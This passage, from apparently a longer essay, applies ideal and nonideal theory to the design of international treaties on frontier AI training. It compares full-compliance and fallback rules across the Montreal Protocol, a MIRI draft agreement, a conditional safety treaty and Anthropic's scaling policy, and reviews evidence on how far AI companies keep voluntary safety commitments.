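Finally, we could ask what all frontier developers should do together. Their unwillingness to comply doesn't answer that question, so a full-compliance rule is the right kind of answer. May's rule for a cooperative scheme can be read as an answer to this question. But Enoch assumes that a group can be an agent, which is doubtful for a dozen rivals with no shared way of making decisions. If they aren't one agent, each developer has to ask what it should do, given what the others do.

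A researcher might ask what a good AI treaty would look like without saying who should adopt it. Enoch thinks everyone's expected conduct is relevant to such questions, because they aren't addressed to anyone whose unwillingness to comply we would have to disregard.

### Whether full compliance has to come first

Enoch thinks ideal and nonideal theory answer different questions, and that both can be worth asking. But he rejects the claim that we must answer the ideal question first.

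Enoch argues that reciprocity does not require that order, even though what I owe you depends on whether you are doing your part. In his example, two employees agree to complain together about an abusive boss. Each has to know what the other owes in the office as it is, not what they would owe each other if everyone, including the boss, behaved well. His point is compatible with May's rule, which assumes compliance only with the terms of one scheme rather than with every demand of justice.

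Some problems exist only because people break rules. Enoch observes that if everyone behaved justly, the theory of just war would be very short and would amount to some form of pacifism. Other problems, such as how to allocate resources, remain much the same when everyone complies. An AI agreement has to deal with both kinds. Even if every developer obeyed, drafters would have to decide which models need approval and how to divide a limited number of training runs. But they would have little reason to decide what to do about a hidden data centre, so full compliance is a poor starting assumption for that question.

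Steinhoff (2015), in *The Uselessness of Rawls's "Ideal Theory"*, makes a harsher case. Rawls tells us which principles would be just *if* everyone complied and society were closed to outsiders. Neither condition holds, so nothing follows about what to do now. To get practical advice, we need an extra premise, which Steinhoff calls a bridging principle. Steinhoff thinks any plausible bridging principle would have a simpler justification without ideal theory. The obvious candidate is that we should strive for a society that meets Rawls's conditions, but that would mean striving for a closed society, which Steinhoff finds absurd.

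The missing premise affects AI treaties, while the point about closed societies hardly does. Even if the risk would be acceptable with every developer keeping to a compute threshold, adopting the threshold might not make anyone safer. If only the careful developers obeyed, the most capable models might come from the careless ones. Drafters would need to estimate how much danger the expected breaches would add, which requires studying noncompliance.

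Steinhoff also argues that anyone who assumed full compliance would abolish penalties, since penalties cost money and nobody would break the rules. Only people trying to raise compliance have a reason to choose penalties. Rawls answers that penalties reassure people who are willing to comply but doubt that others will. That answer fails if those people already know that everyone complies, and on Moen's reading they do. Drafters who test a rule by imagining full compliance should therefore not assume that everyone knows of this compliance when deciding whether they need inspectors.

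### Designing from failures

Steinhoff mainly criticises Rawls's method. Wiens, in *Prescribing Institutions Without Ideal Theory*, proposes replacing it with institutional failure analysis. This means starting with a bad outcome, working out in detail what caused it, and designing institutions to prevent it.

Wiens compares designing an institution to designing a house. An architect decides where the walls and windows go, and an engineer works out which beams will carry the load. If a window is too wide for any beam, the architect has to change the drawings, but the engineer can't add an interior wall just to make the roof simpler. Wiens thinks philosophers have worked hard on the architecture, meaning the values institutions should embody, but have neglected the engineering.

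Wiens's case study is Allen Buchanan's proposed reform, under which states would recognise a new state only if it respects human rights at home and abroad, is minimally democratic and didn't come about by usurping a legitimate state. These conditions follow from Buchanan's account of legitimate government. Wiens generally worries that people who design institutions this way check proposals against ideal principles and tend not to ask how the institutions would hold up under pressure. An AI treaty open only to states with strict safety laws would invite the same worry. Even if the entry condition sounds reasonable, drafters should also ask whether the states left outside would then train models with no limits.

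Suppose a company gets around a compute threshold by splitting one large training run into four smaller ones. Investigators find that the rule counted each run separately, and that the owner of the rented chips could see all four runs but had no duty to report them. The drafters could respond by counting related runs together and requiring the chip owner to report them, without first working out what a perfect treaty would look like.

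Failure analysis is harder when there are few failures to study. Engineers can learn from bridges that have collapsed, but no international treaty has yet limited frontier training runs, and some of the accidents that drafters fear most could leave no chance to try again. Drafters would have to rely on near misses and the record of other treaties.

### The critique in AI ethics

Criticism of ideal theory reached AI ethics through the debate on algorithmic fairness. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argued that fairness researchers were doing ideal theory on a small scale by describing a fair world, choosing a statistical measure of how far an algorithm's decisions departed from it, and adjusting the algorithm to reduce the gap.

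Fazelpour and Lipton describe a case in which this went wrong. Lipton and other colleagues had used data from graduate admissions in computer science to study algorithms that must admit men and women at equal rates without using gender as an input. The algorithms instead used related information, such as an applicant's subfield. They favoured applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalised those in machine learning, including women. The algorithms equalised admission rates but made admission harder for women in the subfields that most lacked them.

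One of their criticisms is that a fairness measure can reveal a gap between groups but doesn't show what to do when someone else's noncompliance caused it. For example, an employer may find that its algorithm rejects more applicants from one group because schools discriminated against that group years earlier. Fazelpour and Lipton recommend studying what causes such gaps and how an intervention would affect the wider system over time.

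Later that year, Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, asked why ideal theory attracted researchers in the field. One reason was that researchers from different disciplines could easily agree that fairness was good, but not on what it required in particular cases. Another was that the field relied on funding from the industry it studied. Estrada took the term "ideal theory" from the philosopher Charles Mills, who used it for theorising that leaves out actual oppression, which is a broader complaint than the objection to assuming full compliance.

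According to *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison 2025), nonideal theory in AI ethics in the years that followed mostly informed studies of how people deploy and use AI systems outside the laboratory. Pattison applies it to the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which of a model's answers are better, and developers use those judgments to adjust the model. Since this has improved models without anyone first describing a perfectly just AI, Pattison concludes that ideal theory has at most a supplementary role. But the ideal that Pattison does without is a perfect end state. Developers can train a model without one and still assume full compliance, meaning that everyone who rates the model's answers follows the instructions.

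Nobody appears to have applied these arguments to international agreements on frontier AI. The nearest proposal is probably *Bridging the Gap* (2021), which recommends "incompletely theorized agreements" for AI policy, in which people agree on shared goals and norms despite disagreeing about the underlying theory. *Bridging the Gap* cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what such agreements have made possible. Sen would presumably approve, but the proposal addresses disagreement about reasons, not what to do when somebody breaks the agreement.

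### Whether designing for today's conduct entrenches it

Kugelberg and Stemplowska raise a difficulty for anyone who starts from expected behaviour. If we assume that people will never act better than they do now, we may concede too much. We also have to justify whichever level of noncompliance we assume. And people's conduct depends partly on the rules they live under, so rules based on a forecast can help bring about the behaviour it predicts.

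Suppose there are ten frontier developers. Three will respect a compute threshold whatever happens, one never will, and six will respect it only if they expect at least six of their nine rivals to do so. If everyone expects only three developers to comply, the six hold back and the expectation proves correct. An expectation that nine will comply also proves correct, because each of the six then expects eight rivals to comply and joins them.

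A drafter who sees three developers complying today might assume that most will cheat and write a weak agreement that keeps the number at three. An agreement with credible inspections might raise it to nine. The drafter should therefore estimate how many developers would comply under each possible rule, not just count how many comply now.

Enoch accepts that treating violations as mere background can encourage more of them, and that this is a reason to be careful. His example is whether universities should treat mothers and fathers differently in tenure decisions because women do an unfair share of the work at home. Doing so takes account of the unfair division but may also legitimise it. Enoch thinks this conflict is real and that nothing general can be said about how to resolve it.

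The objection does not justify assuming full compliance either. Even in the better outcome, one developer in ten breaks the rule, so the others still need a fallback. Drafters can also overestimate compliance. If they expect nine developers to comply and only three do, those three will have accepted limits that most of their rivals ignore.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska conclude that people who design rules for partial compliance should still check what each rule would do if everyone followed it, because everyone might. For example, the drafters lowered the compute threshold from 10²⁷ to 9 × 10²⁶ operations because they expected developers to under-report by a tenth. If developers are honest, every run between those figures will need an approval that the drafters did not think necessary. Honest developers may also start to under-report if they realise that the regulator has already allowed for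 cheating.

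## The case for writing both into one agreement

Drafters who expect under-reporting could leave the threshold at 10²⁷ operations, where they think it belongs, instead of lowering it, and add a clause about developers who under-report. For example, foreign inspectors might count the operations in such a developer's next three training runs, at the developer's expense. Honest developers would avoid the extra approvals that a lower threshold would require, and there would be no allowance for anyone to exploit.

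The threshold is a full-compliance rule, needed to determine what counts as under-reporting. The inspection clause is a fallback rule that sets the response to under-reporting; otherwise the other parties would have to improvise, and their responses might differ. Supporters of a combined agreement want both rules in one text, so that a party knows before it signs what it owes and what will change if somebody cheats. A complete scheme in May's sense also contains auxiliary rules for breaches, like the inspection clause.

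### Choosing rules in the knowledge that some will break them

Hendrix explains why drafters can work on both rules at once, even if one depends on the other. Physicists would like a unified field theory, from which the separate laws of gravity and the nuclear forces would follow. Such a theory has logical priority over those laws, but nobody yet knows how to build one, so it makes sense to keep studying the forces separately. Hendrix thinks that ideal theory may likewise have logical priority over nonideal theory, and that it may still make sense to work on nonideal theory before ideal theory is finished.

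In reply to Sen's example of the mountains, Simmons says that the heights of two lesser peaks matter conclusively only if both lie on a feasible route to the highest one. Hendrix answers that we may never reach the highest peak, and that it may move because new technology can make a just arrangement unjust or unstable. That is a reason to let the parties to an AI agreement revise its full-compliance rule.

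Hendrix would not support every combined agreement. He worries that academics who spell out an ideal society will build the blind spots of their own institutions into it, and he would rather leave the ideal implicit. A treaty can't leave its main rule implicit, because the parties have to know what they are promising. But a limit on training runs is much narrower than a vision of a just society, so his worry applies less here.

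Arvan's *Nonideal Justice as Nonideal Fairness* gives a more direct reason to include fallback rules. In Rawls's thought experiment, the original position, people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be in the resulting society. They also assume that everyone will comply. Arvan points out that they therefore never consider "nonideal costs", the costs of injustice and of reform, which wouldn't arise if everyone had complied from the start. His example is the American health reform of 2010. Insurers and businesses had to take on the costs of people who might have been healthier under a just system, and Rawls's principles don't settle who should bear such costs.

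Arvan finds the same gap in Sen and Wiens, since neither can tell us how to share the burdens of changing a health system. Sen's approach can show that one system is better than another, and Wiens's can explain why the present one fails.

Arvan proposes a nonideal original position. The people choosing principles there know about their society's injustice and noncompliance but still don't know who they are in it. They want to bring about the ideal, other things being equal, and may weigh that aim against the costs of achieving it. Ideal theory gives them what Arvan calls conditional duties, and they must then agree on how to share the costs fairly.

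Arvan mainly discusses reform movements within a society, but his model can be extended to a treaty. Suppose government representatives choose the terms without knowing whether they represent the leading AI state, a late starter, a state with no AI inspectors or a state whose own company will cheat. They would probably want a compute threshold, because an accident anywhere could harm them. They would also want to know what happens after a breach. They might represent a compliant state, so they would object to giving up training runs to make up for another state's cheating. They might also represent a state without inspectors, so they would object to the same penalty for failing to inspect a data centre as for hiding one.

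Real negotiators know whom they represent, so they can only use the model to test a clause. But before the first breach, they know less about who will need a fallback rule than they will afterwards. Once a government has been wronged or caught breaking the agreement, it will argue for the rule that suits it, which is a good reason to agree on the rule in advance.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have already combined full-compliance rules and fallback rules in the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The most important of these chemicals were CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans. The original treaty, set out in UNEP's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), required each party to freeze its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 percent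 from mid-1998. This schedule is a full-compliance rule because it sets each party's obligations for a given year on the assumption that the others are making the same cuts.

Article 4 required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. The parties could exempt a non-party if they found that it was keeping to the limits and had reported its data, so a state could avoid the ban by complying without joining. When governments extended the treaty to other chemicals, they extended the trade rules too. The *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), for instance, added a ban on importing methyl bromide, a pesticide, from non-parties.

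Such a clause can turn the payoffs of the isolation problem into those of the assurance problem. In the earlier example of the isolation problem, a developer got 5 for breaking the threshold alone and 4 if both complied. Suppose compliant parties refuse to trade with offenders, and losing this trade lowers an offender's payoff by 2. A developer that breaks the threshold alone then gets 3. If both break it, neither refuses to trade, and each still gets 2.

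Article 16 helps with the assurance problem. The treaty could take effect only once at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it, and together they had to account for at least two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986.

A similar condition could help the ten developers from the earlier example, six of which would respect a threshold only if they expected at least six of their nine rivals to do so. Suppose each developer works in a different state, and the treaty binds nobody until seven of those states have ratified it. The six hesitant states can then ratify without much risk, because they owe nothing until the treaty takes effect, and once it does, it binds at least six of each developer's rivals. The states would still need inspectors, because a state that ratifies a treaty may not comply with it.

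Article 5 deals with inability to comply. It let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if its annual consumption of the controlled chemicals was, and stayed, below 0.3 kilograms per person. In 1990 the parties agreed to add a fund to help these countries comply. The amended text, in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, also includes a fallback rule that protects poor parties when rich ones don't do their part. A developing country can notify the others that it is unable to comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived. The parties must then consider the matter at their next meeting, and may not start noncompliance proceedings against the country in the meantime.

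For other breaches, Article 8 of the 1987 text only told the parties to approve a noncompliance procedure at their first meeting. They did not adopt a final version until 1992, and it appears in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). A committee of ten parties hears each case and reports to the rest, who can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the offender's rights under the treaty, including trade rights. A party that has failed despite its best efforts can report itself.

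So the full-compliance rule came first both logically and in time, and part of the fallback followed five years later. That delay was tolerable for chemicals that damage the ozone layer over decades. The parties to an AI treaty might not be able to wait five years, because a developer can complete a dangerous training run in months.

The precedent is weaker in two other ways. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs, so a state gave up fairly little by joining, whereas frontier training has no obvious substitute. Also, each tonne of CFCs adds a little to the damage, so a treaty covering two thirds of consumption prevents much of it. With AI, one dangerous model from the remaining third could cause the catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent.

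### What the MIRI draft requires of every party

The most detailed attempt to combine both kinds of rules for frontier AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that building superintelligence with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They don't use Rawls's distinction, but most of their articles are easy to sort by it.

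The main full-compliance rule is in Article IV. No party may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model, or allow anyone in its territory to do so. The limit for further training of existing models is 10²³. Developers may do training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations if they submit their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. The ban is strict even by the standards of 2025, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model.

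Article V limits chips as well as training runs. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

The number 16 is tied to the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their theoretical speed, would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore do a run that should have been monitored, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow. Ten such clusters working together could complete the prohibited run in about 73 days, so the draft also forbids owners from networking small clusters into a larger one.

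Article VIII restricts research into more efficient training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips, for a reason that would hold even if everyone complied. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a developer could use 10²⁴ operations to build a model that would have taken about 8 × 10²⁵ at the start. The draft also sets up a technical body whose director can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, although the change lapses after thirty days unless the two leading governments approve it.

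One of the draft's deadlines is unrealistic even for willing parties. Each party has 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it into a declared facility. Yet Scher and colleagues, in their own timetable for registering chips, expect governments to need until about day 100 for clusters of 100 H100s and until the second year for clusters of 16. It would be better to set later deadlines for smaller clusters, an option mentioned in the commentary on Article V.

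### What the MIRI draft does about outsiders and breaches

States outside the agreement would find it hard to get AI chips. Parties may normally sell these chips to one another but must normally refuse to sell them to non-parties. They must also refuse to sell non-parties the machines that make the chips. Scher and colleagues present access to chips as a reason to join. The rule resembles the Montreal Protocol's import ban. It differs from the present American restrictions on China because a state can escape it by joining.

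The draft has no general exemption for non-parties that comply, but the commentary suggests an exemption for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and whose status would make membership difficult. Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The terms are harsher than Montreal's for parties that are unable to comply. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. If they cannot track a factory's chips, the factory must stop making them. These rules apply even when no one is at fault, and the draft gives poorer states no extra time or money. One reason for this is that an unmonitored data centre may be equally dangerous whether its government is poor or dishonest. But Arvan's choosers, who might turn out to represent the poor state, would probably ask the other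 states to pay for the inspectors.

A party that discovers a training run above the limit must stop it and report it, and the technical body may later allow the run to resume. This would suit an honest mistake, such as a company miscounting its operations. But the definitions in Article II require the parties to assume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a government that found such a mistake might prefer not to report it. The drafters could avoid this by lifting the assumption for anyone who reports a mistake promptly.

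A party accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The complaint can then go to an Executive Council, which may order extra monitoring, require the offender to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the facilities involved. (Whether force would be justified is a separate question.) Any party with credible evidence may also take such action itself, subject to later review by the council, and the others promise not to retaliate if the action meets the agreement's conditions.

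This procedure would work much better against a small state than against the United States or China. The council initially consists of those two countries and decides by consensus, so each could veto a surprise inspection of its own sites, and presumably also a finding that it had cheated. If either suspected the other, it would have to rely on its own intelligence services and whatever measures it could take alone. Other parties have no vote on the council, even on amendments that bind them. Drafters could reduce the veto problem by barring council members from voting on their own cases, but neither government would readily accept that.

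### Staged adoption

Scher and colleagues also describe how governments might build up to the agreement in stages, although they call this a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and notify each other of major training runs. They would wait until after these steps to negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.

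The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles one part of the second stage, but they have made no comparable promise to announce training runs. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that the political will to go further could appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or near miss.

Fallback rules change duties after a breach. Stages instead deal with governments' lack of the trust and inspection methods that the full agreement needs. In that respect they are like Montreal's schedule of cuts, but unlike that schedule, they have no dates, so a government could stay at the second stage indefinitely without breaking a promise.

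The draft also lacks a condition on ratifications like Montreal's. Its deadlines run from the day it enters into force, but no article sets the conditions for that. Even if drafters think it obvious that both the United States and China would have to join, each government would want that in writing before it began moving its chips.

### A treaty that depends on risk

A treaty can also make a duty depend on danger instead of on a breach. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a "conditional AI safety treaty". AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold. The paper doesn't specify a number, but the earlier proposals it reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The institutes would then examine each model above the threshold during its development, while accredited auditors checked the developer's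 security and management. If the institutes concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that its developer paused.

The duty to pause is conditional on the risk, not on whether anyone else has complied, so it is a full-compliance rule that applies only in dangerous cases.

Suppose the American institute finds an unacceptable risk and a company in California pauses. A company in Beijing is training a similar model, and the Chinese government lets it continue despite the same finding. China has broken the treaty, but the proposal leaves enforcement to each state and doesn't specify whether the Californian company may resume or what the American government may do.

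| | Montreal Protocol | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Dated cuts from 1986 consumption | No new training run above 10²⁴ operations | Pause if institutes find unacceptable risk |
| States outside | Import ban, unless they comply anyway | Chip sales normally refused | No rule |
| Parties unable to comply | Ten-year delay, and later a fund | Chips off until inspectors can verify their use | No rule |
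| Breaches | Help, cautions or loss of rights | Extra monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or force | Enforcement left to each state |
| Entry into force | Eleven ratifications covering two thirds of consumption | No stated condition | No stated condition |

A treaty whose restrictions depend on risk has an advantage when governments disagree about the danger. A government that doubts whether training with 10²⁴ operations could produce anything dangerous has little reason to accept MIRI's ban, but it might agree to pause if its own institute found a serious risk.

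The disadvantage is that the institutes may find the risk too late or not at all. Scholefield and colleagues accept that current tests cannot certify a model as safe. Scher and colleagues prefer a fixed limit partly because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training.

The risk condition also creates a new way to cheat. A government that doesn't want to pause its leading company could ask its institute to be lenient. Foreign testers might not see enough of the model to object, since each institute may have full access only to models developed in its own country. Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to recognise one another's results, so a government would have to trust its rival's testers.

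This proposal could include fallback rules without changing its main idea. Scholefield and colleagues review one candidate, a plan by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify states. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade one of the more promising incentives but don't include a trade rule in their own list of provisions.

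### Anthropic's separate lists

The frontier developer Anthropic has drawn a related distinction in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks first published in 2023. In February 2026 it reorganised the policy to separate what it recommends for the whole industry from what it commits to do alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, still begins with a section called "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety" and has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

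*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes what Anthropic recommends for every developer from what it commits to do itself. Anthropic recommends that, once models reach certain levels of capability, every developer should give a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. It promises to promote this standard but not to meet it regardless of what others do. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had presented some of these recommendations as commitments that Anthropic would keep on its own.

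The recommendations work like a full-compliance rule, since they describe what Anthropic thinks all developers should do together. The unilateral commitments are a minimum that Anthropic promises to meet in any case, like the unconditional duties that a treaty could include. They are not quite fallback rules, because no breach by a competitor triggers them.

Anthropic's version has a weakness as a model for treaties, because the company wrote both lists itself and can revise them without its competitors' agreement. In a treaty, the other parties would have to agree to any change in what a member owes when others fall short.

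### Whether a written fallback invites distrust or withdrawal

Some negotiators might prefer to leave out fallback rules, because a clause about cheating suggests that they expect it. A government that has just agreed to a limit may not welcome detailed rules about what happens if it exceeds that limit.

This objection is weak where a clause applies equally to every party and most breaches would have innocent explanations. Under the Montreal procedure, a party can report its own failure and ask for help, which is hardly an accusation. Arms control treaties also contain clauses about suspected cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every state has joined, gives a party ten days to answer questions about its compliance and allows the others to take collective measures in serious cases.

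This objection is stronger against a clause that permits military strikes. A government might read such a clause as advance permission for a rival to attack, and refuse to join. Scher and colleagues reply that states would consider force whether or not the treaty mentioned it, and that a written clause can strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. Their draft requires an attacker to explain its purpose publicly, to stop once the threat has ended, and not to seize territory or overthrow the government. These limits are worth having if force is likely anyway, but if it isn't, the clause could make an attack seem more acceptable.

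A second objection is that a fallback rule gives a party an excuse to leave. Suppose the treaty lets everyone exceed the compute threshold once one party has done so. A government that no longer wants the limit then only has to accuse another party of breaking it.

Anthropic's policy somewhat supports this objection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The company eventually moved several of its commitments into the list of recommendations.

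But parties would have the same excuse if the treaty left the fallback out. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end it. In a treaty with many parties, any other party may suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes everyone's position. Governments would probably claim that a secret project to build superintelligence does so. If the treaty has no rule on breaches, one hidden training run could release every other party from the threshold. A treaty's own provisions on breach override the general rules, so drafters can use a fallback rule to limit when parties may suspend or end their duties.

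A well-designed clause would require an independent body to confirm the breach, since a government looking for an excuse shouldn't judge whether a breach has occurred. It would also keep the threshold in place for everyone else and penalize the offender, for example by cutting off its chip supply until it admits inspectors again. A government that wanted to exceed the threshold would then gain nothing by accusing a rival.

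No wording can stop a determined state from leaving the agreement. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving, but a state leaving to use those chips has a strong reason to refuse. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that the parties could set up while they still cooperate. For instance, the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either government permanently shut down the other's chips.

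## How far AI developers and states keep their commitments

To decide how much work to put into fallback rules, drafters need some idea of how often the parties will break the main ones. No treaty yet limits frontier training, so most of the evidence comes from voluntary pledges that AI companies have made to governments since 2023 and a few domestic laws.

This evidence could lead a drafter to expect too little compliance with a treaty, or too much. A company that breaks a pledge risks little beyond its reputation, so companies might behave better under a treaty with inspectors and penalties. But the pledges are much less demanding than a strict compute threshold would be, and companies might behave worse if a treaty stopped them from training their next model. Most of the companies in the studies are American, and none of the studies covers secret state projects.

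Findings about compliance also depend on what a study measures. A company can sign a pledge to test its models for dangerous abilities, publish a policy describing the tests, and then skip them to meet a release date. Outsiders can easily check the signature and the policy, but they usually have to rely on the company to say whether it ran the tests.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. These included having testers attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

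Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Results also varied widely between indicators.

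| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk on the list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

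Companies did best where a promise suited them anyway or took little effort. Reporting what a model can do helps to sell it, and all sixteen companies got credit for a forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. They did much worse on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. (Wang and colleagues give the average for weights as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only 17 is possible, because no company met all three indicators, so the other five could not have scored enough points for the higher figure.)

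These scores can be too low, because a zero only means that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not to publish proof that they were keeping the other commitments. A company with excellent security might not describe it publicly, to avoid helping thieves, and a company that shares test results with a government may not be allowed to disclose them.

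The scores can also be too high. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound although they made no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues awarded such points for any constructive step because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter test.

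Even an accurate score wouldn't show that the pledge had any effect. A company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 could meet the red-teaming commitment without changing anything. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report, some months after signing, what they have done about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 had to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in February 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories against that deadline. None got better than a B-, and six got an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

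Four more companies signed later, making twenty. By late 2025, twelve had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken their promise. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

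Well after the deadline, about 60 percent of the signatories had kept the part of the pledge that was easiest to verify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored what the twelve frameworks promised on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have promised considerably more by adopting commitments already in one another's frameworks.

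Stelling and colleagues based Anthropic's score of 34 percent on what its documents commit it to do, not on how many of its promises it kept, and they warn that practice may differ. They also found that the wording often makes a breach hard to identify. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. A company that says it will pause "as appropriate" can continue training and still claim to have followed its policy.

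Several frameworks also measure risk relative to what competitors are doing. A company that accepts any risk a rival's model already creates has in effect written a fallback rule for itself, and one careless developer could lower the standard for the rest. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has learned something or just found its commitment inconvenient to keep.

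Very little direct evidence exists on whether companies follow their safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies pay outsiders to find out. At the time, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews.

More recent grades cover conduct more broadly, but are harder to interpret. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, released an index in which seven experts graded nine companies. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that Anthropic led in five of six areas, while the industry as a whole had reversed some of its earlier red lines and did badly on preventing existential catastrophe. The same week, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a third-party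 review that found leading companies quietly retreating from some safety protocols. If companies can retreat without notice, a grade for past policy is weak evidence of how they will behave later.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has imposed legal duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models and requires their providers to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework.

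More than two dozen companies had signed by the time the duties took effect, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. None of the large Chinese developers was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI matters less than a refusal to sign the Seoul commitments, because Meta must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does. A company that did not sign the Seoul commitments had promised nothing. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained this power only in August 2026, so there is hardly any record of enforcement yet.

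Mistral's case also shows how public records can understate compliance. METR listed it as a Seoul signatory with no published framework. But Mistral had signed the European code, so it may have given regulators a framework that the public couldn't see. It would score zero in a study of public documents, even if the AI Office found that it had done everything the code required. A treaty body with access to confidential reports could avoid some of these mistakes.

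### California's SB 53 and other state laws

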